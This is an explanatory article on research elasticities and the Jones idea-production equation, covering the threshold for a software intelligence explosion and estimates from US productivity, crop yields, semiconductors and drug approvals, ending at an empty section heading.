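# Research elasticities: the evidence from agriculture, semiconductors, software and AI algorithms

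## What research elasticities measure and why one is a threshold

Research elasticities are numbers that relate the speed of technical progress in a field to the amount of research under way there and the stock of earlier findings. (In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another.) Research elasticities come from the theory of economic growth, where Paul Romer's 1990 model made growth depend on the number of people looking for new ideas. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a more general equation. Economists have fitted that equation to whole economies, crops, medicines and computer chips, and since 2024 researchers have also fitted it to software and the algorithms behind AI.

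In most fields, the elasticities show how much extra research it takes to keep progress going. AI raises a further question because AI systems can do AI research. If they did all of it, each improvement would enlarge the workforce that produces the next one. Progress might then accelerate even with no new computing hardware, an outcome known as a software intelligence explosion, or it might peter out. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle". In the simplest model, which one occurs depends on whether a single ratio of elasticities is above or below one.

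### The Jones law of motion

Jones's equation, in the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use, is

g(A) = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here A is the technology level, meaning the measured stock of past discoveries, such as crop yield, chip density or algorithm efficiency. Its growth rate is g(A), E is research input, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Economists can measure research input by counting researchers, but more often they divide research spending by researchers' wages, as *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) does. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Without the division, input would appear to grow just because a richer economy pays its scientists more.

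The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when research input rises by 1% and the technology level stays the same. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. At λ = 0.5, they make only about 41% more because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". There is no agreed value, but Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because weighting researchers by their wages already counts less talented recruits for less, and partly because duplication should matter less when a field expands over decades than when it doubles its staff in a year.

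The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly further proportional improvement gets harder as the technology level rises. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given staff can achieve; at β = 2 it cuts that rate to a quarter. Many papers write the same thing with φ (phi), which equals 1 − β. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A shows why:

new discoveries per year = θ · A^φ · E^λ

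φ is the percentage change in new discoveries per year when the stock of past discoveries is 1% larger and research input is unchanged. A positive φ means old discoveries help researchers make new ones, for example by providing better instruments. A negative φ means earlier researchers have made the easy discoveries and left the hard ones.

The two notations are easy to misunderstand. Suppose φ = 0.5, so β is also 0.5. When the stock doubles, the same researchers add about 41% more to it each year, but the growth rate falls by 29% because the stock is twice as large. Ideas have become harder to find in the sense usual in this literature, since Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

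### Returns to research effort and the growth-rate ratio

The ratio r = λ/β goes by the name of the returns to research effort. It is the number of doublings of the technology level that each doubling of research input eventually yields, and this meaning follows from solving the equation, which takes two steps. Multiply both sides by A^β, and the left-hand side becomes the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Then add up over time:

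A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ × (the accumulated total of E^λ)

Suppose research input had been twice as large at every date. The accumulated total would be 2^λ times as large. Once that total was much larger than the starting stock, A^β would also be 2^λ times as large, so A would be 2^(λ/β), or 2^r, times as large. With λ = 1, doubling research input eventually quadruples the technology if β = 0.5 but raises it by only 41% if β = 2.

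To estimate r it is often enough to know two growth rates. Suppose that A and E both grow exponentially. Then g(A) is constant, so the product A^(−β) · E^λ on the other side of the equation must be constant too, and that can happen only if the rise in one factor exactly offsets the fall in the other:

λ · g(E) = β · g(A), and therefore r = λ/β = g(A)/g(E)

If a technology doubles every two years while the research behind it doubles every three years, r is 1.5. This ratio of growth rates is the simplest estimate of r, and many published estimates involve little more than this division.

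However, two steadily growing series determine only the ratio of λ to β, not whether both are large or both are small. Estimating them separately requires growth rates that vary. Bloom and colleagues therefore assume λ = 1 when they report a β for each of their fields, so their β is in effect 1/r. If they had assumed λ = 3/4, every β estimated this way would have been a quarter smaller and every r would have been the same.

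The ratio can also be misleading when growth is uneven. If a field's staff has not changed for thirty years but its technology is still improving slowly, the input growth rate is zero and the ratio is infinite, whatever the true r. A recent surge in hiring makes the ratio too low, because most of its results are yet to come. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio is reliable if input rises steadily and λ is large, but that in realistic cases it can differ from more careful statistical estimates by a factor of three or more.

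### Two conditions for acceleration

There are two common views about the conditions under which progress would speed up on its own, and they rest on different assumptions about who does the research.

Suppose first that the number of researchers, E, is fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(−β) = A^(φ−1). A 1% rise in the technology level therefore changes the growth rate by φ − 1 per cent, so growth accelerates only if φ exceeds one. This is a demanding condition, because a 1% larger stock of discoveries must lead the same people to make over 1% more new discoveries a year. If φ equals one, the growth rate stays constant, as in Romer's model. If φ is below one, the growth rate declines. The technology still improves, but only as a power of time, linearly if β = 1 and with the square of time if β = 0.5. Steady exponential growth then requires a steadily growing number of researchers,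 and Jones explained modern growth by arguing that a growing population had supplied them.

Suppose instead that the technology supplies the researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out this case in its plainest form. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems, counted in human-equivalent hours of research per unit of computation, and let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Research input is then E = cA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

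g(A) = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

A 1% rise in A now changes the growth rate by λ − β per cent. The rise still makes the next improvement harder to find, which costs β per cent, but it also adds 1% to the research force, which is worth λ per cent. Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β. So long as β is positive, that is the same as saying that r exceeds one. (If β were zero or negative, any positive λ would do.)

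In terms of φ, the condition is λ + φ > 1, which is easy to compare with the case of fixed staff. If λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, progress slows down when a fixed human staff does the research and speeds up when the technology does it, even though discovery is equally difficult in both cases. A φ below one is therefore not an argument against accelerating AI progress. Nor should we expect progress in corn breeding to accelerate because its r is above one, since better corn cannot do the breeding research.

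Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches the same threshold by a slightly different route. With the feedback in place, absolute progress per year is proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. If that exponent is zero, growth is linear; between zero and one, it is faster than linear but slower than exponential; at one, it is exponential; above one, it is hyperbolic, meaning that A approaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this exponent r, which has a different meaning in most of the other papers. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, Ord's exponent is 1.5 and the returns to research effort are 2, although both quantities cross one at the same point.

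In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) restates the conventional argument in terms of data: if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown, then r has been above one, and progress should accelerate once algorithms multiply the inputs. Trammell thinks this inference is incomplete, because there may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. The simple model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, but it explains why it matters whether r is above or below one.

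### A worked example

Suppose λ = 1, AI does all the research, and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. At every stage of the second doubling, A is twice what it was at the same stage of the first, so its growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times as high. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the same rule in its simulations, with an extra factor for the share of labour in research, which is one here.

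With β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last: 12 months, then 8.5, then 6, then 4.2. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. With β = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. With β = 2, each takes twice as long as the last, so the fifth takes 16 years. The table gives the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, and the time a fixed human staff would need for them with the same λ and β and the same first year.

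| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, AI does the research | Ten doublings, fixed human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 71% as long | 40 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 | equally long | 10 years | about 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | twice as long | about 1,000 years | about 350,000 years |

The middle row applies only when r is exactly one. An r even slightly above one gives acceleration and an r even slightly below one gives a slowdown, but near one both changes are so gradual that they would be hard to tell apart over a few doublings.

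The value of r determines whether the growth rate rises or falls, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply it changes. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is again 2, but each doubling now takes 84% as long as the one before. The whole infinite series takes about 75 months, compared with 41 in the first example.

The infinity need not be taken literally, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models does so. A hyperbolic curve may describe a process well over many doublings and then fail as the process nears some limit, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that later runs short of food. In Forethought's model, r falls a little with each doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling on how efficient software can become. If r is above one today, progress would then accelerate for a period whose length depends on how far off the ceiling is.

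### How the units of measurement change r

The example assumed that E is proportional to A. Without that assumption, the threshold changes. Erdil and colleagues give a case from ordinary growth theory where research input is the economy's capital. Output is proportional to A times capital to the power α, and a constant share of output goes into new capital. In steady growth, output and capital grow at the same rate, so g(A) = (1 − α) · g(E), and the growth-rate ratio then requires r = 1 − α. Above that value, growth is hyperbolic. If α is a third, the threshold for r is two thirds, because capital as well as technology raises output, which in turn adds to research input.

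The same thing happens, less visibly, when someone changes the unit in which they measure progress. Chip-makers can count transistors per millimetre or transistors per square millimetre. For a square grid, the second number is the square of the first. Call the first A and the second B, so that B = A². The growth rate of B is always double that of A, and the Jones equation becomes

g(B) = 2θ · B^(−β/2) · E^λ

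The exponent on research input is still λ, but β has halved, so r has doubled. The doubling also follows from the growth-rate ratio, because the numerator is twice as large and the denominator is unchanged. If one engineer reports r = 0.8 in the first unit and another reports r = 1.6 in the second, they agree about both the chips and the research.

Changing the unit does not change whether progress accelerates. If research labour is proportional to A, it is proportional to the square root of B. Substituting this into the equation for B gives an exponent of λ/2 − β/2, which is positive exactly when λ > β, as before. In the new unit, the threshold for r is therefore 2.

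Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the technology level "has no natural units", and so adds another elasticity, η (eta), which is the percentage by which the supply of automated research labour rises when the measured technology level rises by 1%. The condition on efficiency becomes λη/β > 1. Squaring the measure of technology halves both β and η, so λη/β doesn't change. One is therefore the threshold for r only when η is one, that is, when A is measured so that doubling it doubles the supply of automated research labour.

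Some of the other elasticities also depend on the unit. With β = 1.5 in the first unit, φ is −0.5, so past discoveries seem to make new ones harder. In the squared unit, β is 0.75 and φ is 0.25, so they seem to help. Acceleration with a fixed research staff requires φ to exceed one, which happens only when β is negative. Changing the unit in this way doesn't affect whether that condition is met, because it never changes the sign of β.

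This is a practical difficulty for AI because much of the available data does not measure inference efficiency, the efficiency of running a model. Inference efficiency has an η of one almost by definition. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to run a model, the same computers can run twice as many copies, and if the copies do research, the research force doubles. Epoch AI points out that its figures for computer vision measure training efficiency, and those for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) measure how many trials a system needs. Halving the computation needed to train a model does not in itself double the number of copies that can run afterwards. An r of 1.4 for training efficiency might therefore correspond to an r above or below one in the unit that matters, depending on η, which the data do not provide.

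Logarithmic scales cause a further problem because they change the form of the equation as well as its exponents. Ord notes that a chess player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs that gain a steady number of Elo points a year are therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in those odds. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing as A whichever measure grows exponentially when research input does, perhaps after a delay, because the Jones equation assumes that relationship. This test rules out raw Elo points in many cases, but both A and A² pass it.

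If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that the condition for reaching infinity in finite time is therefore the same for any two measures that grow without limit together. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the measure, because a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not.

### Falling research productivity

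Much of the evidence on research elasticities consists of estimates of a simpler quantity, research productivity, which is the growth rate of the technology level divided by research input (the number of researchers). Bloom and colleagues find research productivity falling nearly everywhere they look. That decline does not by itself show that returns to research are low or rule out a self-sustaining acceleration.

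The conclusion does not follow, because research productivity can fall while growth accelerates. With λ = 1, research productivity equals θ · A^(−β), so it falls whenever β is above zero and the technology is improving. Acceleration under full automation requires only that β be below one. Any β between zero and one therefore gives both, as in the first row of the table. After two doublings at β = 0.5, A has quadrupled and research productivity has halved, but the research force has also quadrupled, so growth is twice as fast as at the start. A fall in research productivity does refute Romer's assumption that β is zero, which Bloom and colleagues set out to test.

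A steeper fall in research productivity also doesn't mean a lower r. When a technology grows at a constant rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research input rises, whatever β is. β is the rate of that fall divided by the technology's growth rate. In semiconductors, the standard example, research productivity fell by about 7% a year, faster than in the US economy as a whole, while transistor counts grew by about 35% a year. That gives a β of 0.2, the lowest positive value in the study, compared with more than 3 for the economy. Bloom and colleagues argue that research productivity fell so steeply because better chips were so valuable that firms kept adding researchers long after the easy gains had gone. If λ = 1, a β of 0.2 means an r of 5. This r applies to transistors per chip, though, and doubling the transistors on a chip does not necessarily double the research that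 anyone can do with it.

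## US growth and the number of researchers

The argument over research elasticities began with the US economy as a whole, because government statistics allowed economists to check a prediction of Romer's 1990 model. In the notation of the later Jones equation, Romer assumed that λ and φ both equal one. That makes β zero, and the equation reduces to

g(A) = θ · E

A constant number of researchers then keeps productivity growing at a constant rate for ever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. A permanent research subsidy would permanently raise the growth rate.

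### Romer's assumption and Jones's test

Romer set φ at one partly because ideas are nonrival, so one person can use a design without leaving less of it for anyone else. An engineer today may have no more schooling than one a century ago, but gets more done by drawing on a hundred more years of designs. *Draft for comment*, a history of these models written for the Roots of Progress website, also cites Romer's calculation that if incomes had grown by 2% a year for a thousand years and reached $40,000 in 2000, the average income in the year 1000 would have been a hundredth of a cent, too little to live on. Growth must therefore have sped up over the millennium, so there was little historical reason to assume that research was getting harder. Still, Romer described unending exponential growth as "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and left it to later evidence whether research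 opportunities were running out.

Jones reported in 1995 that the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in the United States had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly one million in 1987. By Romer's equation, growth should also have risen about fivefold, from 2% a year to roughly 10%, but it had hardly changed.

Jones concluded that φ must be below one, which allows a growing number of researchers to produce steady growth. The technology level then grows r times as fast as research input, which must eventually grow at the same rate as the population because researchers cannot keep becoming a larger share of the workforce. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year, a φ of 0.5 gives long-run growth of 2% a year and a φ of −2 gives only 0.33%. A permanent research subsidy makes the economy richer but raises its growth rate only temporarily. Jones (2021),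 in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for more than fifty years, helped by rising education and a rising share of effort going into research, and that growth could slow markedly once these stop rising.

In the late 1990s, several economists defended the idea that research productivity is constant by pointing out that a larger economy makes more kinds of product. If the number of products rises as fast as the number of researchers, each product has as many people working on it as before and improves at the same rate. Growth then stays flat even though research on each product is as productive as ever. Whole-economy data cannot rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues also studied individual crops, diseases and chips, and found research productivity falling in most of those cases too. The opposite possibility is that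 research gets harder within every product line but people keep opening up new lines, as they did with electric power and then semiconductors. Whole-economy data do count against this, because research productivity for the economy as a whole would then have held steady rather than fallen.

### An estimate for the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues extended Jones's comparison back to the 1930s. They measure the level of technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour, capital and other inputs do not explain. To measure research input, they divide the government's figure for investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The investment figure is mostly R&D but includes the cost of making software, music, books and films.

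Research input measured in this way rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. The extra research input accounts for a factor of 23, and slower TFP growth for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The fall therefore comes much more from eighty years of expanding research without any acceleration in growth than from the recent slowdown. Research productivity recovered slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth picked up, but the economy has had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

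Research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%, so β is a little over 3. It was 3.4 in the 2017 working version, and Erdil and colleagues give 3.1 as the central estimate of the 2020 version. If β is 3.1 and λ is one, r is 0.32. At that value, permanently doubling research input eventually raises TFP by about 25%, and doubling TFP takes more than eight times as much research input. Dividing the growth rate of TFP by that of research input gives nearly the same r. Between 1948 and 2014, TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, a ratio of about 0.27.

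Both figures are far below one, and also below two thirds, the threshold in the earlier example where research input was the economy's capital and capital had an exponent of one third. But they average over industries with very different returns (in semiconductors, β was only 0.2), so they are weak evidence about any single technology such as AI software.

The inputs to the calculation may also be wrong. The measure of research includes spending on films, which probably does little for productivity, and leaves out research done abroad, which American firms also draw on. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that one might add foreign research, or remove the part of TFP growth that comes from moving workers and capital to better uses, but they expect no reasonable adjustment like these to reverse the downward trend. Such an adjustment could still change r a good deal, because r is a ratio of two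 growth rates and an error in either one directly affects it.

### Separating λ from β

Erdil and colleagues fitted the full Jones equation to the same annual data for 1948 to 2014, using a version with random fluctuations so that TFP could fall in some years, as it did between 1976 and 1983. Their best fit has β at 5.4, λ at 1.3 and r at about 0.25. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. Among the refits with a positive λ, r had a standard error of only 0.06. The standard errors of λ and β were about 0.8 and 2.5, each more than 45% of the estimate.

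The difference arises because research input and TFP rose together, and two steadily growing series can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β. Estimating λ and β separately requires years in which research input was unusually high or low for the technology level of the time, and the US data contain almost none. Growth in such years would show how much extra researchers contribute when the difficulty of the research is unchanged.

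The correlation between the two series is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ between two explanatory variables reduces the effective number of observations for separating their effects by a factor of 1 − ρ². Here that gives

67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 67 × 0.051 ≈ 3.4

Sixty-seven years of data therefore provide about as much information as three independent observations. The Jones equation has three unknown constants (θ, λ and β), and estimating them requires at least four data points, even with the simplest random term.

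A more basic difficulty is that the data barely show any effect of research input on productivity. Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which λ is zero, meaning the number of researchers has no effect. The p-value was 0.13, meaning that if research had no effect, chance alone would produce an apparent effect at least this strong about 13% of the time. Economists usually look for less than 5%. In six of the 100 refits λ was negative, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the series gives only weak evidence that this measure of research influences TFP, and that anyone who believes it does must have other grounds.

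There is reason to think that research affects productivity, since somebody has to develop new machines and methods before firms can use them. A p-value of 0.13 does not come close to showing that λ is zero, and the best estimate is above one. The test could miss even a strong effect, because the measure of productivity is noisy and the measure of research rises smoothly. But the narrow range for r holds only if research input has an effect and this series is the right measure of that input. If firms' productivity depends mainly on some other kind of research that grew at a different rate, r could be well outside that range.

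To get around the shortage of data, Neves and Sequeira pooled many studies in two meta-analyses, which Erdil and colleagues summarise. The first, from 2018, found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. The second, from 2020, found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input, the "stepping on toes" effect. These results would correspond to a φ somewhat below one and a λ well below one, whereas Bloom and colleagues assume a λ of one and obtain a φ of about −2. The meta-analyses do not establish whether r is above or below one, because it could be either when a small λ is divided by a small β. Studies in this literature also often measure ideas by counting patents, which may not track TFP.

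### Are today's researchers less able?

The number of American researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that this expansion must have changed who becomes a researcher. If the most able people were already in research, each wave of recruits lowers researchers' average ability. This decline would then explain part of the apparent increase in the difficulty of research.

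Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. Since 1960 the spread of earnings has widened among both researchers and other graduates, as would be expected if colleges had begun to admit less able students. Surveys that follow the same people over time also show that researchers who leave for other graduate jobs earn less than those who stay, while people who move into research earn more than the non-researchers they leave behind. If people who switch are typical of those near the borderline, the borderline researcher is less able than the average one. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because far more people went to college. They also cite Danish research that found a substantial drop in the average IQ of new doctoral students after a policy change expanded enrolment.

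Bloom and colleagues argued that their measure already allows for less able researchers, since they earn less and so add less to spending. Ekerdt and Wu reply that dividing spending by the average wage undoes this correction. Suppose ten researchers earn $100,000 each, and a laboratory then hires ten more who are half as able and earn $50,000 each. Spending rises from $1 million to $1.5 million, and the average wage falls to $75,000. Dividing spending by the average wage gives 20 researchers, which is the headcount, although the laboratory has the equivalent of only 15 of the original staff. The right divisor is the wage for a fixed amount of ability, which nobody can observe directly.

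Bloom and colleagues had partly conceded the point, noting that as more people attend college, graduate earnings may understate how fast the cost of hiring a researcher of a given quality has risen. They therefore repeated their calculations using GDP per person instead and got similar results. This strengthens the evidence that research productivity has fallen, but it does not measure how researchers' ability has changed.

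Correcting for the fall in ability nearly doubles r. Ekerdt and Wu's plain count of researchers between 1960 and 2017 gives a φ of −0.8, so β is 1.8 and r is about 0.56. Bloom and colleagues, who use a different period and a different measure of input, get a lower r of 0.32. The correction makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high, and since long-run growth is proportional to r in these models, r rises to about 1.03.

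That figure is very uncertain, because the survey that identifies researchers by what they do at work dates only from 1993, and the results for earlier decades rely on census occupations and an assumed shape for the distribution of ability. Even after the correction, β is close to one, whereas Romer's assumption requires it to be zero. But the correction shows that the economy-wide r could be three times the usual estimate. It is also relevant to automated research, because copies of an AI system are all equally able, so adding more of them does not lower average ability.

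### Patents and productivity growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth in output. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that this treats every influence on growth as a change in research. Stricter regulation or a loss of competition would lower measured research productivity even if researchers produced as many ideas as before. They therefore examine separately how many ideas research produces and how much growth those ideas produce.

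Their data match patents to nearly all private-sector US firms with employees from 1977 onwards. Over about four decades, the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose. It fell among listed companies, which earlier studies had relied on, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Patents also became more responsive to spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on R&D tended to obtain 0.26% more patents, compared with 0.48% more by the 2010s. Because patents might have become more trivial, the study also counts "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar rose as well.

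For the second step, Fort and colleagues compared the growth of each firm's stock of patents with the growth of its sales per worker. The two are positively related, and the relationship has not weakened. However, the growth in sales per worker not explained by firms' own patents has slowed, particularly since 2002. One possible cause they mention is that firms now gain less from each other's ideas.

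These are correlations, and patents cover only some ideas. If unpatented ideas matter more for growth and have become scarcer, patent data would not show it. The paper also conflicts less with Bloom and colleagues than its title suggests, because it divides new discoveries by research input, while they divide the growth rate by research input. The first ratio can rise while the second falls, as in the earlier example with φ at 0.5. If patents are a fair count of discoveries, a rising number per dollar is evidence against a φ of −2, but it is compatible with a β above zero.

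The remaining disagreement is about why growth did not rise as research increased. Jones reports that TFP growth in US private business fell from 1.1% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6% in 2003–2022, and he includes the increasing difficulty of finding ideas among the causes. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay based on an earlier version of the patent study, attributes the slowdown to markets instead. It cites research by Decker and colleagues in which the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. On this account, good inventions still appear, but the firms that make them no longer expand as they once did.

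Weaker competition could plausibly explain a slowdown of that size, but it is much less likely to explain the whole gap between research and growth. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, research productivity fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, before the slowdown that the essay tries to explain. Even since 1977, R&D spending has tripled in Fort and colleagues' data while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. To reconcile this with Romer's equation, worsening markets would have had to cut growth to a third of what it would otherwise have been.

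A smaller effect of this kind would still bias r. If markets have become worse at spreading good ideas, TFP has grown more slowly than technology, and estimates of r based on TFP are too low. But Jones attributes part of the high US growth of the past fifty years to declining misallocation, as workers and capital moved to where they produce more. In that case, some of the growth attributed to research in these estimates came from this reallocation, and the true r is lower than estimated.

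## Crop yields and medicines

A single crop is easier to study than a whole economy. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* points out that people measure corn much as they did 150 years ago, while manufactured goods such as cars have changed a great deal. There are also fairly good records of research spending on each major crop. Economists have studied agricultural research since the 1950s, when Zvi Griliches worked on hybrid corn, and Fuglie's (2009) *Economic Returns to U.S. and Global Agricultural Research* calls agriculture the most heavily studied sector. Most of this older work estimates a financial rate of return, which can be high even when r is low.

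### Rates of return and elasticities

A rate of return compares the money value of research results with their cost. Suppose a country's harvest sells for $50 billion a year, and research costing $1 billion a year raises yields by 1% a year. Each year's research adds $500 million to every later harvest, a return of 50% a year. Over the next forty years the country quadruples its research spending, but yields still grow by only 1% a year. Research productivity has fallen by three quarters, and r is about 0.29 (1% divided by research growth of 3.5%). Yet the harvest is now worth almost $75 billion at the old prices, so $4 billion of research adds nearly $750 million a year, a return of about 19%.

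The return on research stays high because a discovery improves the whole harvest. The return equals research productivity times the value of the harvest, divided by a researcher's pay, so a larger harvest raises it without making discoveries easier. The size of the industry doesn't affect r, which depends only on percentages.

Rao and colleagues reviewed 492 studies, with 3,426 estimates of the return to agricultural research, and concluded that recent returns "appear as high as ever". Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, cite this as evidence that researchers have not become less productive. The review is good evidence that farm research remains a worthwhile investment, but weaker evidence about research productivity, because returns could also have stayed high if harvests became more valuable relative to researchers' pay.

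### Four crops

Bloom and colleagues studied corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. They measured the technology level by average US yield per planted acre, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. They then compared each year's research with yield growth over the following five years. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

They measure research input as public and private US research spending on each crop, divided by graduate earnings, as in their estimate for the whole economy. The narrow definition covers plant breeding and genetic modification, including work on insect resistance and nutrient use. The broad definition adds crop protection, such as developing herbicides and pesticides.

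Take corn under the narrow definition. Between 1969 and 2009 research input rose 23-fold, or 7.8% a year. If yields had kept growing at the same rate, research productivity would also have fallen 23-fold. But yield growth itself fell by a factor of about 2.3, so research productivity fell 52-fold, or 9.9% a year. Over the whole period yields grew by an average of about 1.38% a year, which gives

β = 9.9/1.38 ≈ 7.2, and with λ = 1, r = 1/7.2 ≈ 0.14

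At that value, permanently doubling corn breeding research would eventually raise yields by about 10%, and doubling yields would take nearly 150 times as much research. The broad definition gives an r of 0.22, so doubling research would eventually raise yields by about 17%.

The table gives the results for all four crops, with the growth-rate ratio in the last column.

| Crop and average yield growth | Research counted | Rise in research input, 1969–2009 | Fall in research productivity | β | r = 1/β | Growth-rate ratio |
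|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 1.4% a year | Narrow | 23-fold (7.8% a year) | 52-fold (9.9% a year) | 7.2 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| | Broad | 5.3-fold (4.2%) | 12-fold (6.2%) | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Soybeans, 1.2% a year | Narrow | 23-fold (7.9%) | 19-fold (7.3%) | 6.3 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| | Broad | 7.3-fold (5.0%) | 5.8-fold (4.4%) | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Cotton, 1.4% a year | Narrow | 11-fold (5.9%) | 3.8-fold (3.4%) | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
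| | Broad | 1.7-fold (1.3%) | Rose by 1.3% a year | −0.9 | None | About 1 |
| Wheat, 0.9% a year | Narrow | 6.1-fold (4.5%) | 12-fold (6.1%) | 6.8 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | Broad | 2.0-fold (1.7%) | 3.8-fold (3.3%) | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

r is between 0.14 and 0.40 in seven of the eight cases, compared with about 5 for transistors per chip. The exception is cotton under the broad definition, where research input grew slowly and yield growth sped up. The negative β for cotton is probably an unreliable estimate rather than a sign that cotton research gets easier as yields rise, because it depends heavily on how fast yields happened to be growing at the start and end of the period. The same problem explains why the last two columns disagree most for cotton and wheat.

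Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that yields of all four crops grew linearly, so counting discoveries as percentage improvements affects the result. The effect is modest for corn. Its yields rose by about 70% over the period, so research productivity falls about 30-fold if we count added bushels, compared with 52-fold if we count percentage gains. The choice does not affect r, because a β of 7.2 and a φ of −6.2 describe the same data.

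Yields also rise when farmers use more fertiliser or machinery, and total factor productivity accounts for these inputs. *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth* puts US farm productivity growth at 1.42% a year between 1910 and 2007. Output grew by 1.58% a year and inputs by 0.16%, so nearly all the extra output came from higher productivity. Bloom and colleagues found broadly the same pattern for farming as a whole as for single crops, in that research grew but productivity growth did not rise. Alston and Pardey confirm this pattern with their own data but dispute what it means.

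### New drugs and years of life

For medicines, Bloom and colleagues compare the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year with the drug industry's research spending. Between 1970 and 2015 research input rose about 15-fold, or 6.0% a year, while the number of approvals roughly tripled. Approvals per researcher therefore fell about fivefold, or 3.5% a year. By 2007 they had fallen elevenfold, but approvals then picked up.

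Bloom and colleagues do not report a β for drugs because approvals are a count, not a growth rate. But if A is the total number of drugs approved so far and λ is one, new drugs per researcher equal θ · A^φ. Since A only grows, drugs per researcher can fall only if φ is negative, which means that β is above one and r is below one. This conclusion assumes that all drugs are equally important. If newer drugs do more good than older ones, the count understates progress and r could be higher.

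Bloom and colleagues measure the benefits more directly by estimating the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease. They multiply each disease's share of all deaths by the average years of life lost to it and by the percentage fall in its death rate. They measure research input by counting either all scientific publications about the disease or only those that report clinical trials.

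| Disease | Period | Rise in publications | Fall in years saved per publication | Rise in trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24-fold | 25-fold |

Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. Each cancer trial saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields discoveries may become easier to make before they become harder.

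The size of the decline depends on how one measures progress. Bloom and colleagues count years of life instead of percentage gains because US life expectancy has risen roughly linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years a decade. Guzey and colleagues point out that this differs from the definition of an idea used for crops and chips. They argue that each extra year of life probably takes more ideas than the last, because the risk of death rises steeply with age. They calculate that if life expectancy is the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical research productivity rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. The medical data therefore cannot give a value of r comparable with the crop estimates.

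### Research that pays off decades later

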